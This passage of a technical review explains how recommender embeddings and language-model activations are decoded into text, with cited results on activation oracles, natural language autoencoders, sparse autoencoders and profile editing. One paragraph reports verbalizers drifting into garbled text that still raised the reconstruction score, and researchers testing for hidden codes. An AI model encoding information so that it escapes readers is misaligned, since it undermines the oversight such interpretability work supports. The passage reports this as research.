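| Another image's embedding | 21.1% |
| A vector of zeros | 20.3% |
| No embedding, in training or testing | 22.0% |

A decoder given the embedding of the wrong picture scored 64%, because many questions have a likely answer. The correct embedding added about 12 percentage points. A somewhat larger model that could see the picture scored 84.3%.

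The information that survives in an embedding is mostly general. The best scores were 62.7% on natural images, 23.7% on text in photographs and 15.2% on documents, where the answer is often an exact word or number. If user embeddings behave similarly, a decoder should recover "likes thrillers" more easily than "only the ones under two hours". This extrapolates from images, and user embeddings are also much smaller, with perhaps 20 to 100 numbers compared with 768 to 4,096 here.

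Scores rose sharply for models that could encode the picture and the question together, reaching 65.6% for the best one. An embedding made for one question can leave out everything else, whereas an ordinary embedding has to work for questions that nobody has asked yet. Describing a user embedding in words poses the same problem as using an ordinary embedding, since user embeddings are trained to predict the next purchase rather than to preserve facts a reader might want.

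Li and colleagues also compared their results with a standard benchmark of how well embeddings pick the right item from a set of candidates. The two benchmarks ranked the models differently. An embedding can therefore be very good for recommending but contain relatively little that a decoder can put into words.

A low score doesn't prove the information is missing, because it may be there in a form this decoder can't use. On an earlier set of questions, updating all the decoder's weights scored 57.0%, while training only a small set of added weights scored 38.0% with the same embeddings. Training on 25,000 conversations instead of the full 738,000 also cut the score, to 30.7%.

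### Recovering what someone watched

Texts with a right answer, such as film titles, are the easiest to check. In *Large Language Model Can Interpret Latent Space of Sequential Recommender*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built RecInterpreter to test whether LLaMA-7B could name the last ten films a person had watched, given the vector a recommender computed from those films. They trained only a linear adapter between the recommender and the language model, leaving both unchanged.

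With vectors from three of the four recommenders tested, LLaMA named more than five of the films for over 35% of the test users. A control that listed the ten most popular films for everyone got none right for 75% of users, so LLaMA was not just naming popular films. This control is weaker than a shuffled vector, because a decoder could do better than the popularity list by learning which films people tend to watch together.

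In an easier version, LLaMA received two vectors, from before and after the person watched one more film, and had to name that film. Accuracy on MovieLens ranged from 53% to 98% depending on the recommender. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 95 people, in which case the best result would be 93 correct answers. On video games, where titles are longer and sometimes in Chinese or Japanese, accuracy ranged from 17% to 86%.

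RecInterpreter shows that an adapter can recover specific information from a recommender's vector, but that information is a person's viewing history rather than their tastes. A person whose history includes *Cape Fear* and *The Shining* might like horror, like films from a certain period or share an account with someone who does. Most recommenders already store the history, so recovering it from the vector is useful mainly as a test of the adapter.

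Yang and colleagues then applied the method to a recommender that generates a vector for the ideal next film, which may not match any film in the catalogue. About 28% of the titles LLaMA produced for these vectors were not in the MovieLens data. They see this as a way to recommend films beyond the catalogue, but LLaMA could equally have made up answers. Nobody can check, because a generated vector has no correct title.

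### Describing a language model's own activations

Most recent work on decoding vectors into words concerns the hidden activations of language models. An activation often needs no adapter, because the model that describes it is usually a copy of the model that produced it. SelfIE, a 2024 method, inserts an activation into a prompt and asks a copy with no extra training to interpret it. This works to some extent, but training the copy for this task works much better.

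*LatentQA* (2024) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. It gives the other model an instruction, such as to bring up quantum mechanics, and records that model's activations later in the conversation. The instruction indicates what the activations should contain, so it can be used to write questions and correct answers. *Activation Oracles* (2025) calls the question-answering model an activation oracle and trains it on this kind of data combined with other tasks, about a million examples in total. Training one for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on a single high-end chip.

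*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the words around an activation and answers from those, so its answer can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose someone writes "I adore slow French films" and an oracle reports that the model represents this user as liking slow films. The oracle may only have recovered the sentence, which doesn't show how the model will treat the user.

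One way to rule this out is to keep the text the same and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses copies of a model that have each learned to hint at a different secret word. When the copies process identical text, the descriptions of their activations differ, which text inversion can't explain. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead keeps the candidate answers fixed and swaps in a different activation to check that the answers' ranking changes.

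An oracle can also guess an answer from the question itself. Asked "Does this user like comedies?", it will answer even if it can't read the activation, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the answer comes with no sign of how certain the oracle is. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) therefore uses one model to turn the activation into text without seeing any question, and another to answer the question using only that text. A missing answer is equally hard to interpret. The concept may be absent from the activation, or the oracle may be unable to put it into words, a distinction made in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026).

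### Training on the round trip

All these decoders learn from supplied texts, and ELM's profiles show how flawed such texts can be. In an appendix, Tennenholtz and colleagues proposed rewarding the decoder for its consistency score instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did something similar at Anthropic with the activations of its Claude models.

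A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training minimizes the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², so it needs no human-written descriptions of what activations mean. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several texts for each activation and becomes more likely to write those that led to better reconstructions.

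Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. The vague paragraph that scored 0.95 on cosine similarity gets an FVE of 0, because always predicting the average is exactly what the denominator measures. Had Tennenholtz and colleagues reported this number for films, it would have been much clearer how much of each vector the text conveyed. Their successors' autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

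A low squared distance does not require z to be readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers gradually began to produce garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and penalised the verbalizer for moving away from that style. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French before reconstruction. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

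The texts are still often false in their details. For example, the verbalizer described a passage about Korean historical records by naming a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims were also more reliable when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference isn't consistent enough to show reliably which individual claims are false.

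A recommender stores one vector per user, so there are no neighbouring words to compare. A rough equivalent would be to fit one vector to each half of a person's ratings, decode each into a profile, and trust the claims that appear in both.

None of the studies of activations described here tests a decoder on a real person's likes and dislikes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come fairly close, reporting that their texts reveal traits of the user that one could infer from the conversation, such as gender or occupation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for the age group of blog authors and the native language of people writing essays in English. For almost every wording of the question, a language model guessed these traits more accurately from descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. So activations can contain information about a writer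 that the model doesn't use when asked directly. That information might include preferences, but these are harder to test for because a person's taste for calm films, unlike their age group, usually isn't on record.

### Identifying a vector without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that even perfect reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to pick out the right activation. The text can still be wrong about what the activation does.

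For example, in the catalogue where every calm film is French and every French film is calm, a verbalizer might describe everyone with a high weight on calm as someone who "likes French films". The reconstructor, trained alongside it, learns to turn that phrase into a high weight on calm, so the reconstruction is perfect even though the description is false. Paraphrasing the description as "enjoys cinema from France" doesn't reveal the error, because the reconstructor will map that to the same vector. The description would also pass the tests for hidden codes, because its words have their ordinary meaning and only the claim is wrong.

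A reader that didn't train with the verbalizer could expose the error, but only if the test includes a loud French film. The films used to check a description should therefore not follow the patterns in the training films.

Recovering the vector isn't necessary either. If a description of one of Eldagla and colleagues' two common directions led a reader to reconstruct the other, the description would do poorly on semantic consistency, even though both directions give responses almost the same scores. For a preference vector, it makes more sense to compare the scores that the original and reconstructed vectors give to a varied set of items, because those scores determine what the person is shown.

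## Simulations in which the true preferences are known

Researchers cannot observe a real person's preference vector, so the tests so far have compared translations with proxies such as the person's next purchase or another model's description of them. In a simulation, researchers choose each user's preferences, generate behaviour from them, and then check how much of the chosen preferences a method recovers.

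The largest simulation described here comes from *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, by Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues at Amazon, whose sparse autoencoder appeared earlier as a way to find directions without tags. Their method depends on the claim that each user embedding is roughly a sum of a few behaviour patterns, such as "dog lover" and "new parent".

### Why an averaged vector is a weighted sum

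Kozaczuk and colleagues assume that each pattern k leads to a purchase of product z with probability p_k(z). Each user has a weight w_k on each pattern. The weights are never negative, they sum to one, and most are zero. For each purchase, the user draws a pattern according to the weights and then a product according to that pattern, so the probability of buying z is Σ w_k p_k(z).

Now give each product an embedding f(z), and let the user's embedding u be the average over everything they bought. With enough purchases, this average is close to its expected value:

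u ≈ Σ_z [Σ_k w_k p_k(z)] f(z) = Σ_k w_k [Σ_z p_k(z) f(z)] = Σ_k w_k d_k.

Here d_k is the average embedding of the things someone with only pattern k would buy. If d_k is (1, 0) for dog lovers and (0, 1) for new parents, a user who is 0.7 dog lover and 0.3 new parent has a preference vector of about (0.7, 0.3).

Recovering the weights from the embedding is harder. Suppose a third pattern, gardeners, is at (0.6, 0.8). Then 0.475 of a dog lover plus 0.375 of a gardener also gives (0.7, 0.3), and we can't tell from this one user's embedding which combination is right.

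A sparse autoencoder looks for directions that work for the whole population. It computes

ŵ = ReLU(Eu + b) and û = Dŵ,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and the columns of D are the learned directions, each of length 1. Training adjusts E, b and D to minimise ‖u − û‖² + λ Σ ŵ_j. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total weight, which pushes most weights to zero.

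The penalty can also favour a false combination over the true one, because the autoencoder doesn't require weights to sum to one. In the example, the true weights total 1.0 and the false ones only 0.85. An autoencoder can therefore learn all the right directions and still give an individual the wrong weights.

To name a direction, a language model reads about ten users with a high weight on it and ten random users with none, and describes what distinguishes the two groups. One resulting name was "Premium_Dog_Food_Buyers". The model also gives each name a confidence score, and Kozaczuk and colleagues ignore those below 0.6.

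### 75 patterns and 100,000 shoppers

For the simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 invented 75 patterns, including "marathon runner" and "tea lover". Kozaczuk and colleagues gave each of 100,000 synthetic shoppers between two and six patterns with random weights. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote a purchase history for each shopper in proportion to those weights. The histories had a median of 55 orders, of which 5% to 20% were noise.

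When the researchers averaged the text embeddings of the product names, as in the derivation, the autoencoder recovered most of the patterns, even after they compressed the embeddings to 16 numbers. The derivation holds only approximately for a transformer, a type of neural network that processes a whole sequence of purchases together. So they also trained a transformer recommender on the purchase histories and tried to decompose its 256-number user embeddings.

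The table compares the autoencoder with three older methods. K-means groups similar users and describes each user by their closeness to the group centres. Independent component analysis looks for directions along which users vary independently, and principal component analysis looks for perpendicular directions with the most variation. A pattern counts as found if some estimated direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the pattern's true direction. Alignment is the cosine between a user's estimated and true weights, averaged over users.

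| Method | Patterns found | Alignment with true weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 97% (73 of 75) | 0.58 |
| Independent component analysis | 59% | 0.53 |
| K-means | 52% | 0.45 |
| Principal component analysis | 0% | 0.25 |
| Linear formula fitted to the true weights | – | 0.78 |

The autoencoder found nearly every pattern but was much worse at identifying a particular shopper's patterns. For the shopper who is 0.7 dog lover and 0.3 new parent, an estimate of 0.45 dog lover and 0.55 coffee connoisseur would have an alignment of 0.58. A profile based on that estimate would omit the new parent pattern and wrongly include the coffee connoisseur one. Methods of this kind can't exceed the linear formula's 0.78, so part of the error comes from the embedding and part from the autoencoder.

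The autoencoder also tends to split one pattern into several directions. With 300 directions available for 75 patterns, it can lower its penalty by giving different groups of dog lovers their own direction. Merging directions that point in similar ways raised the median correlation between a direction's weights and its best-matching pattern's weights from 0.28 to 0.54, but lowered the alignment slightly, to 0.54.

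The simulation didn't check the names that the method gives to directions against known answers. Kozaczuk and colleagues could have tested whether a language model would come up with "tea lover" after reading the histories of tea lovers, but they skipped this step because they could match directions to patterns numerically.

### Random directions as a rival

Kozaczuk and colleagues discuss two recent criticisms of sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders with frozen random directions can match fully trained ones on language models' activations when the dictionary has many more directions than the vectors have dimensions. In that case, a good score would be weak evidence that training had discovered anything. Cui and colleagues (2026) showed that sparse autoencoders can fail to recover a language model's true features.

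In reply, Kozaczuk and colleagues ran the strongest of Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines on their averaged synthetic embeddings. The baseline did about as well as the trained autoencoder only when the embeddings were small, with 300 directions sharing as few as 16 numbers. They didn't run it on their real datasets because those have only four directions per number. This is a good answer for the simulation, but for real users it assumes that the ratio of directions to numbers is what matters, and running the baseline on the real datasets would have settled the question.

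### Finding real people with a typed query

Real users' true weights are unknown, so Kozaczuk and colleagues tested whether the named directions help to find people who match a query such as "coffee enthusiasts". A language model scores each direction's name and description for relevance to the query from 0 to 10, and the system ranks users by their weights on the directions that score at least 5. If 20% of all users match the query but 40% of the top-ranked users do, the lift, which is the ratio of the second percentage to the first, is 2.

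The first dataset contains the Amazon purchases of 5,027 American consumers, who also answered a survey. In six tasks, the system used purchases from before 2021 to predict who would later buy, for example, gardening or baby products. In two others, it used purchases from 2021 onwards to look for people who said they had become parents or moved home in 2021. The second dataset is MovieLens, with embeddings from two transformer recommenders, SASRec and BERT4Rec.

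| Method | Shopping categories | Life events | Films, SASRec | Films, BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.93 | 5.30 | 2.53 | 2.38 |
| Independent component analysis | 1.86 | 4.75 | 1.99 | 2.08 |
| K-means | 1.85 | 4.29 | 2.16 | 2.41 |
| Text baseline | 1.39 | 2.13 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

The lifts for categories and life events aren't comparable, because the maximum possible lift is lower for more common groups. About 54% of the shoppers bought pet products, so the lift for pet owners can't exceed 1.86 even with a perfect ranking. New parents were 5% of the survey's respondents, so their lift could reach 19.

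The autoencoder and K-means, both followed by the same naming step, easily beat the text baseline. That baseline embeds the query and the names of what each person bought or watched, then ranks people by cosine similarity. Most of the improvement on shopping categories therefore seems to come from splitting the embedding into parts and having a language model name them, whichever splitting method is used. When Kozaczuk and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Llama 3.3 for the naming, the autoencoder's lead over independent component analysis on life events shrank from 0.32 to about 0.03.

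The autoencoder and K-means ranked users about equally well on films, with no significant difference in lift, but the autoencoder gave a score to 98% of the users who matched a query, compared with 81% to 85% for K-means. Its descriptions of an audience were also less repetitive. For people who watched the *Jurassic Park* films, the five most characteristic K-means directions were all varieties of comedy, while the autoencoder's included thrillers, action sequels and "1990s B-grade sci-fi action".

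The film results also depend on the crude rule that three matching titles make someone a fan. This rule labels 1,724 of the 6,040 users as fans of samurai cinema and only 517 as Tarantino fans, probably because it matches a title anywhere inside a longer one. The samurai film *Ran* would then also match *A Clockwork Orange* and *Dr. Strangelove*, which contain the same three letters.

Kozaczuk and colleagues also searched for groups defined by age, gender and occupation, which users had reported themselves. The autoencoder's lift was about 2.0 and the text baseline's 1.28, so its advantage doesn't depend on matching titles. (It also makes sensitive facts about users easier to search for.)

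### Naming what annotators reward

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues apply the same tools to people's choices between chatbot responses. They subtract one response's embedding from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences, so each direction represents a way two responses can differ. They use only 32 directions per dataset, and about four are active for each pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values on a direction and describes the difference, such as "uses emojis".

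They also test each description by having a smaller model read only the description and mark which response in each of 300 new pairs fits it better. They keep the description if these marks correlate significantly with the direction's actual values. This resembles a round-trip test that checks predictions without recovering the vector.

Finally, they fit a logistic regression that predicts people's choices from the directions and the difference in length. Across seven datasets, the named directions gave about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead builds the autoencoder into the reward model. GPT-4o names the autoencoder's features from the texts that activate them, and the paper sorts the features by whether they correlate positively or negatively with human preference.

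The true preferences are not known here, but some annotators had explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the directions active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive directions. The directions' names therefore have some connection to the reasons people give, although the high match rate for inactive directions suggests that the judge was lenient.

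An accurate name can still mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Most of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so they probably didn't dislike sustainability. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that the topic was usually irrelevant to the question. A profile that said "dislikes sustainability" would predict these annotators' choices but misdescribe their views.

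They also used the names to choose what to personalise. Annotators differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Learning each person's weight on that direction alone, from up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions by as much as 1.1%. Eldagla and colleagues found no gain on the same dataset when they learned a general deviation for each person. Limiting personalisation to one quality that people clearly disagree about may make a small difference easier to detect.

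In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) object that pipelines like this learn their features separately from the reward, so the features may not matter to people's choices. They train several small reward models, called experts, together with a router that sets how much each expert counts for a given prompt. They add penalties that encourage the router to use few experts at a time and the experts to give different scores.

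They tested this on real choices from Reddit, grouping the prompts' known topics into academic, professional, cooking and fiction. The model didn't receive these labels. On average, 84.8% of the prompts that most strongly activated an expert belonged to the expert's main topic, compared with 60.8% without the penalties, which lowered accuracy by about 2.7 percentage points. The labels provide known answers for real data, but they record only the subject of each question. Knowing that an expert handles cooking questions doesn't reveal what kind of answer it rewards.

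### Yes-or-no questions

Simulated users can also answer questions. Austin, Korikov and colleagues (2024) introduced PEBOL in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation*. PEBOL asks questions such as "Are you interested in movies with patriotic themes?" and turns the answers into numerical beliefs about every item in a catalogue.

PEBOL represents the user's utility for an item as a Beta distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. The distribution has parameters α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). Both parameters start at 1, which makes every value equally likely. After each answer, a language model trained to recognise entailment (whether one text implies another) estimates the probability w that the item's description implies the preference the user just expressed. PEBOL then adds w to α and 1 − w to β.

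Suppose the user says yes to animated films, and the entailment model gives *The Lion King* a probability of 0.9 and *Titanic* 0.05. The parameters for *The Lion King* become 1.9 and 1.1, with a mean of 0.63, and those for *Titanic* become 1.05 and 1.95, with a mean of 0.35. The user then says no to romance, which PEBOL rewrites as "not romance". If the model gives the two films probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 for this statement, their means become 0.65 and 0.29.

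The result is a preference vector with one entry per item. It needs no embedding, and it is easy to follow because each entry is a running total of answers. But α + β grows by one after every answer, including irrelevant ones. If a description gives no clue about romance and w is 0.5, the parameters go from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.5). This narrows the distribution, so PEBOL's estimate for the item becomes more certain even though the answer added no information about the item.

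To choose a question, PEBOL can draw a random utility for each item from that item's distribution and pick the item with the highest draw. This favours items whose estimated utility is high or uncertain. A language model then extracts a short aspect of the chosen item that earlier questions haven't covered and writes a question about it.

Austin and colleagues simulated 100 users for each catalogue of 100 items. Each user wanted one item, and GPT-3.5 read that item's description and answered for the user. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which averages over users a value of 1 if the right item comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on, with 0 if it falls outside the top ten. After ten questions, PEBOL scored 0.27 on restaurants, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro scored 0.12 and 0.17 when they ran the conversation by themselves. On films, the scores were 0.18, 0.09 and 0.15, in the same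 order.

Random guessing would score 0.03, so PEBOL clearly learns something. But seven perfectly chosen questions with reliable answers would single out one item in 100, and PEBOL is still far from doing so after ten. Questions about restaurants rarely split a catalogue in half, and the model that answers may interpret a description differently from the model that judges entailment.

The simulation also makes the task easier than it would be with people, because the simulated user answers by consulting the same description that PEBOL uses to update its beliefs. Someone choosing a restaurant has no such description in mind, may like many of the options, and might say yes to "cosy" when they mean what reviews call "cramped". Austin and colleagues list their reliance on simulated users as the first limitation.

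### Guessing preferences from actions

*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) works in the other direction, from behaviour to words. A language model attempts a task, such as writing an email from notes, using its current list of the user's preferences. It then compares its attempt with what the user wrote and revises the list to explain the difference. It repeats this up to three times for each example, and splits compound preferences into parts that can be right or wrong separately.

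The model then scores each preference against each of the user's other examples, from −2 (the example strongly contradicts it) to +2 (strongly confirms it). PREDICT drops a preference if its average score is below 0.25. For instance, if "use emojis" scores 2, −1 and −1, its average is 0, so PREDICT drops it. This check guards against plausible claims based on only one example, which tend to stay in decoded profiles.

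One test used a small grid of coloured shapes, where each simulated user liked one colour and one shape and disliked another of each. The average overlap between the inferred and true lists of preferences was 0.49, measured as the number of preferences in both lists divided by the number in either. An inferred list of four with three right would score 0.6. The users also picked up objects they had no opinion about when these lay on their path, and the written record didn't include the reason. This is a small version of the inversion problem, since some of the behaviour came from convenience rather than preference.

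In the writing tests, GPT-4o played the user. A language model scored how clearly each text showed the user's true preferences, from −2 to +2.

| What the writing model received | Emails | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.07 | −1.49 |
| Preferences inferred by PREDICT | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| The user's earlier texts | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Both | 1.64 | 1.32 |
| The true preferences | 1.84 | 1.68 |

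For emails, showing the model earlier texts worked as well as giving it PREDICT's descriptions, and for summaries it worked better. The earlier texts worked particularly well for strong formats such as a screenplay, while PREDICT did better with tone, such as being sharply critical. Combining the two worked better than either alone, so each contained information the other lacked.

PREDICT's descriptions could also lead to the right kind of text without matching the true preferences. For a user who wanted the style of a tweet, PREDICT might infer "use hashtags for emphasis" and "include emojis", which lead to similar texts. These descriptions would score poorly on a test that compares the wording of the two profiles, but would mostly pass a test of behaviour. The difference would matter if the user later asked for a letter, since someone who likes the style of tweets may not want hashtags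 there.

### How far simulated users resemble people

Simulated users usually have preferences in the form the method assumes. The synthetic shoppers are mixtures of patterns with non-negative weights, which is also what the autoencoder looks for, so neither can represent a dislike. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues chose preferences for their simulated writing users that differ from a language model's default style, so that satisfying them would visibly change the text. Real preferences may be weaker or coincide with the default.

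The simulated users' language is also unusually easy to interpret. GPT-4o both produced the texts for the users in the writing task and inferred their preferences, so a phrase like "intensely emotional" probably had the same meaning in both steps. Real people use such words differently from one another, contradict themselves and leave out whatever seems obvious to them.

In the synthetic purchase histories, the most popular 1% of products account for 51% of purchases, compared with 19% in the real Amazon data. A transformer trained on the synthetic histories ranked the held-out purchase in its top ten 93% of the time. In Tan and colleagues' tests on real consumers, the best sequence model did so 58% of the time on average, although the models may have ranked different numbers of products in the two tests. Similarly, user vectors in reward models helped more with simulated users than with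 real ones.

These differences make failures in simulation more informative than successes. A method that can't recover the preferences of simulated users who fit its assumptions is unlikely to do better with people, while a high score shows only that the method works when those assumptions hold. The alignment of 0.58 is therefore probably optimistic for real shoppers.

The synthetic shoppers also never describe themselves. Kozaczuk and colleagues know each shopper's exact weights, so a language model could write a statement for each shopper, and an encoder could be tested on recovering the weights from it. To make the statements realistically imperfect, the model could have some shoppers exaggerate the habits they aspire to and leave out the ones they regret. Impulse buys and gifts could separately distort their purchases. Because the researcher would set each of these influences, they could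 measure how much each one adds to the encoder's error.

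## Interventions that edit the text or the vector

If someone changes "romance" to "crime" in their profile, crime films should rise in their recommendations, and their other tastes should count as much as before. A recommender can predict choices well and still fail this test (see the first section). If the ranking does change this way, the recommender must be using the words that changed.

Researchers can also edit the vector directly. Comparing the effects of text edits and vector edits helps to locate a failure, which may occur because the text doesn't affect the vector or because the vector doesn't affect the recommendations.

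### An edit that raised every rating

Ramos and colleagues designed User Profile Recommendation (UPR) to give people this kind of control. A language model reads a person's reviews and writes a profile. A second model reads the profile and a film's title, and predicts how the person would rate the film from 1 to 5. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, repeated this work and then tested edits. Their default second model was GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters.

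One study reproduced UPR's accuracy on Amazon film reviews. UPR's NDCG@10 was 0.945, compared with 0.948 for matrix factorization. The scores are high because each model only had to order films the person had already chosen to review. Ranking those films by popularity scored 0.898.

One edit replaced a profile that described a liking for romantic comedies with one whose favourite genre was crime and mystery thrillers. The model's internal representation of the profile moved smoothly. The model then rated 110 romance, 110 action and 110 crime films with each profile. The average rating rose by 0.070 after the edit, with increases of 0.086 for crime, 0.066 for action and 0.059 for romance. The differences between genres are within chance. Crime films gained about four places out of 330, and their share of the top 50 went from 28% to 30%. A milder edit, which kept the romantic comedies and added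 action scenes and thrillers, raised ratings by 0.195, again about equally for all three genres.

To see why, Mamie and van den Bergh split each predicted rating into four parts:

ŷ(profile, film) = m + a(profile) + b(film) + c(profile, film).

Here *m* is the overall average, *a* is how generously the model predicts this person will rate, *b* is how good it predicts the film will be, and *c* is the interaction, or how well the film suits the person. Changing *a* moves all of a person's ratings together without changing their order. Only *c* can put different films at the top for different people. The variation in each part was measured over 25 real profiles and 24 films.

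| What the model read about each film | Film | Profile | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 48.3% | 47.6% | 4.1% |
| Title and description | 35.5% | 48.5% | 16.1% |

The profile therefore mattered about as much as the film, but mostly by changing how generous the ratings were overall. The interaction looks less negligible if we consider only b and c, which determine the ranking. With descriptions, c makes up 16.1 of those 51.6 points, or 31%. Different profiles produced somewhat different rankings, but the edits suggest that the differences had little to do with genre.

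### Steering the profile's representation

Mamie and van den Bergh next changed the activations directly instead of editing the words. They took the difference d between the average activations for crime and for romance, multiplied it by a strength α, and added it at the positions of the profile's words. Doing this in the last layer would not have changed how the films ranked, because the rating there is a weighted sum of the activations, so adding αd changes every film's rating by the same α(w·d), where w is the list of weights. They used three earlier layers, where the change could still affect how the model processed the film's description.

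A probe (a simple classifier applied to activations) initially estimated a 6% probability that the profile represented a taste for crime films. Intervening at a strength of 4 raised this to 100%. Yet the average rating of crime films fell slightly, from 3.999 to 3.991, and their average rank moved by at most 0.2 places at any layer.

The probe's reversal is partly guaranteed, because the added direction is the same difference that the probe measures. The direction may also represent taste poorly. A probe trained to identify the dominant genre in users' actual review histories was right 44.9% of the time, while always answering "romance" would have been right 53.0% of the time. The experiment shows that a large change in a probe's reading can leave recommendations unchanged, but it doesn't prove that no direction in the model would have changed them.

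The most basic problem appeared in a test of whether UPR personalises at all. For each of 200 users, the models ranked one film the user had liked among 99 the user had never interacted with. The score was each model's average percentile for the liked film, which would be 0.5 by chance.

| Model | What it learned to predict | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorization | Which films people choose | 0.806 |
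| Most popular films | – | 0.697 |
| Matrix factorization | Ratings | 0.547 |
| UPR, titles | Ratings | 0.542 |
| UPR, titles and descriptions | Ratings | 0.510 |

UPR's interaction was four times as large with descriptions as with titles alone. But UPR with descriptions was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so the extra variation between profiles apparently didn't reflect what people like.

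### Why ratings teach generosity

Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training objective. Every training example pairs a person with a film they chose and reviewed, so none pairs a person with a film that doesn't suit them. The model can reduce its error a great deal by learning who rates generously and which films are good, but only a little by learning who likes what.

A model that learns which items people pick has a different incentive. Suppose it gives each film i a score sᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities with

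P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Adding the same amount to every film's score does not change the model's predictions, as in the Bradley–Terry model, so learning which users rate generously does not improve them. A profile can improve the predictions only by raising some films' scores relative to others.

The diagnosis is somewhat overstated, because people give different ratings to the films they choose. If someone watches ten war films and rates most of them poorly, those ratings are evidence about their taste. Koren and colleagues also found interpretable tastes in ratings. But a person who avoids horror altogether leaves no horror ratings to learn from.

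The two versions of matrix factorization support the diagnosis. Neither uses text, and the one trained on ratings did almost as badly as UPR, so natural language can't be the only cause. But part of the gap between the two versions comes from popularity. The liked films had about twice as many training interactions as the others, which is why a list of popular films reached 0.697 without using any information about the user. Personal taste accounts for at most the difference between 0.697 and 0.806.

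Retraining UPR to predict choices would have been the decisive experiment, but Mamie and van den Bergh didn't do it. The closest available evidence comes from other systems that encode profiles and learn from choices.

### Two vectors in one space

One such system is TEARS (Penaloza, Wu, Gouvert and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4-turbo reads up to 50 of a person's ratings and writes a summary of about 170 words, without naming any titles. A text encoder turns the summary into one vector, z_s, and an existing recommender turns the ratings into another, z_r. A shared decoder converts either vector into a probability for every item in the catalogue. Training raises the probability of the items the person rated 4 or higher and lowers that of the rest, including items the person never rated.

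The decoder can serve both vectors only if they have a common space. Each encoder outputs bell curves, as VPL's does, with means μ and standard deviations σ, and Penaloza and colleagues penalise the distance between the text's curves and the behaviour's curves. They measure it by optimal transport, the least work needed to reshape one heap of probability into another. For these bell curves, the formula reduces to

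‖μ_s − μ_r‖² + ‖σ_s − σ_r‖².

Suppose the text's means are (1.0, 0.5), with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both entries, and the behaviour's means are (1.5, 0.5), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. The squared difference in means adds 0.25 to the penalty, and the squared differences in standard deviations add 2 × 0.04, for a total of 0.33.

For recommendations, TEARS mixes the vectors:

z = αz_s + (1 − α)z_r.

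In the film example from the first section, a person's past behaviour might give the vector (1.5, 0.5), which favours calm films, while their edited profile gives (0.5, 1.5), which favours funny ones. The mixing weight α sets how much the profile counts relative to past behaviour. With α = 1, the recommender uses only the profile. With α = 0.5, it uses the average of the two vectors, (1, 1), and gives calm and funny equal weight.

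Accuracy was usually best with a mixture of behaviour and text. On Netflix ratings, NDCG@20 was 0.540 for the behaviour-based recommender, 0.509 for text alone and 0.544 for the best mixture. Replacing the summary with a count of the genres in the person's history gave 0.542, so on this dataset the summary added very little beyond genres.

### Swapping someone's favourite genre

In the largest edit, GPT-4-turbo rewrote each summary to swap the person's favourite and least favourite genres. Penaloza and colleagues measured how strongly a genre featured in the top 20 before and after the edit, from 0 (no film has the genre) to 1 (every film does). The table shows the results on MovieLens with recommendations made from the text alone. It also compares averaging the two vectors during training with concatenating them and passing the result through a small network.

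| Training | Accuracy from text (NDCG@50) | Rise of new favourite | Fall of old favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged, with transport penalty | 0.273 | 0.740 | 0.470 |
| Averaged, without it | 0.251 | 0.410 | 0.261 |
| Concatenated, with transport penalty | 0.269 | 0.610 | 0.425 |
| Concatenated, without it | 0.230 | 0.063 | 0.185 |

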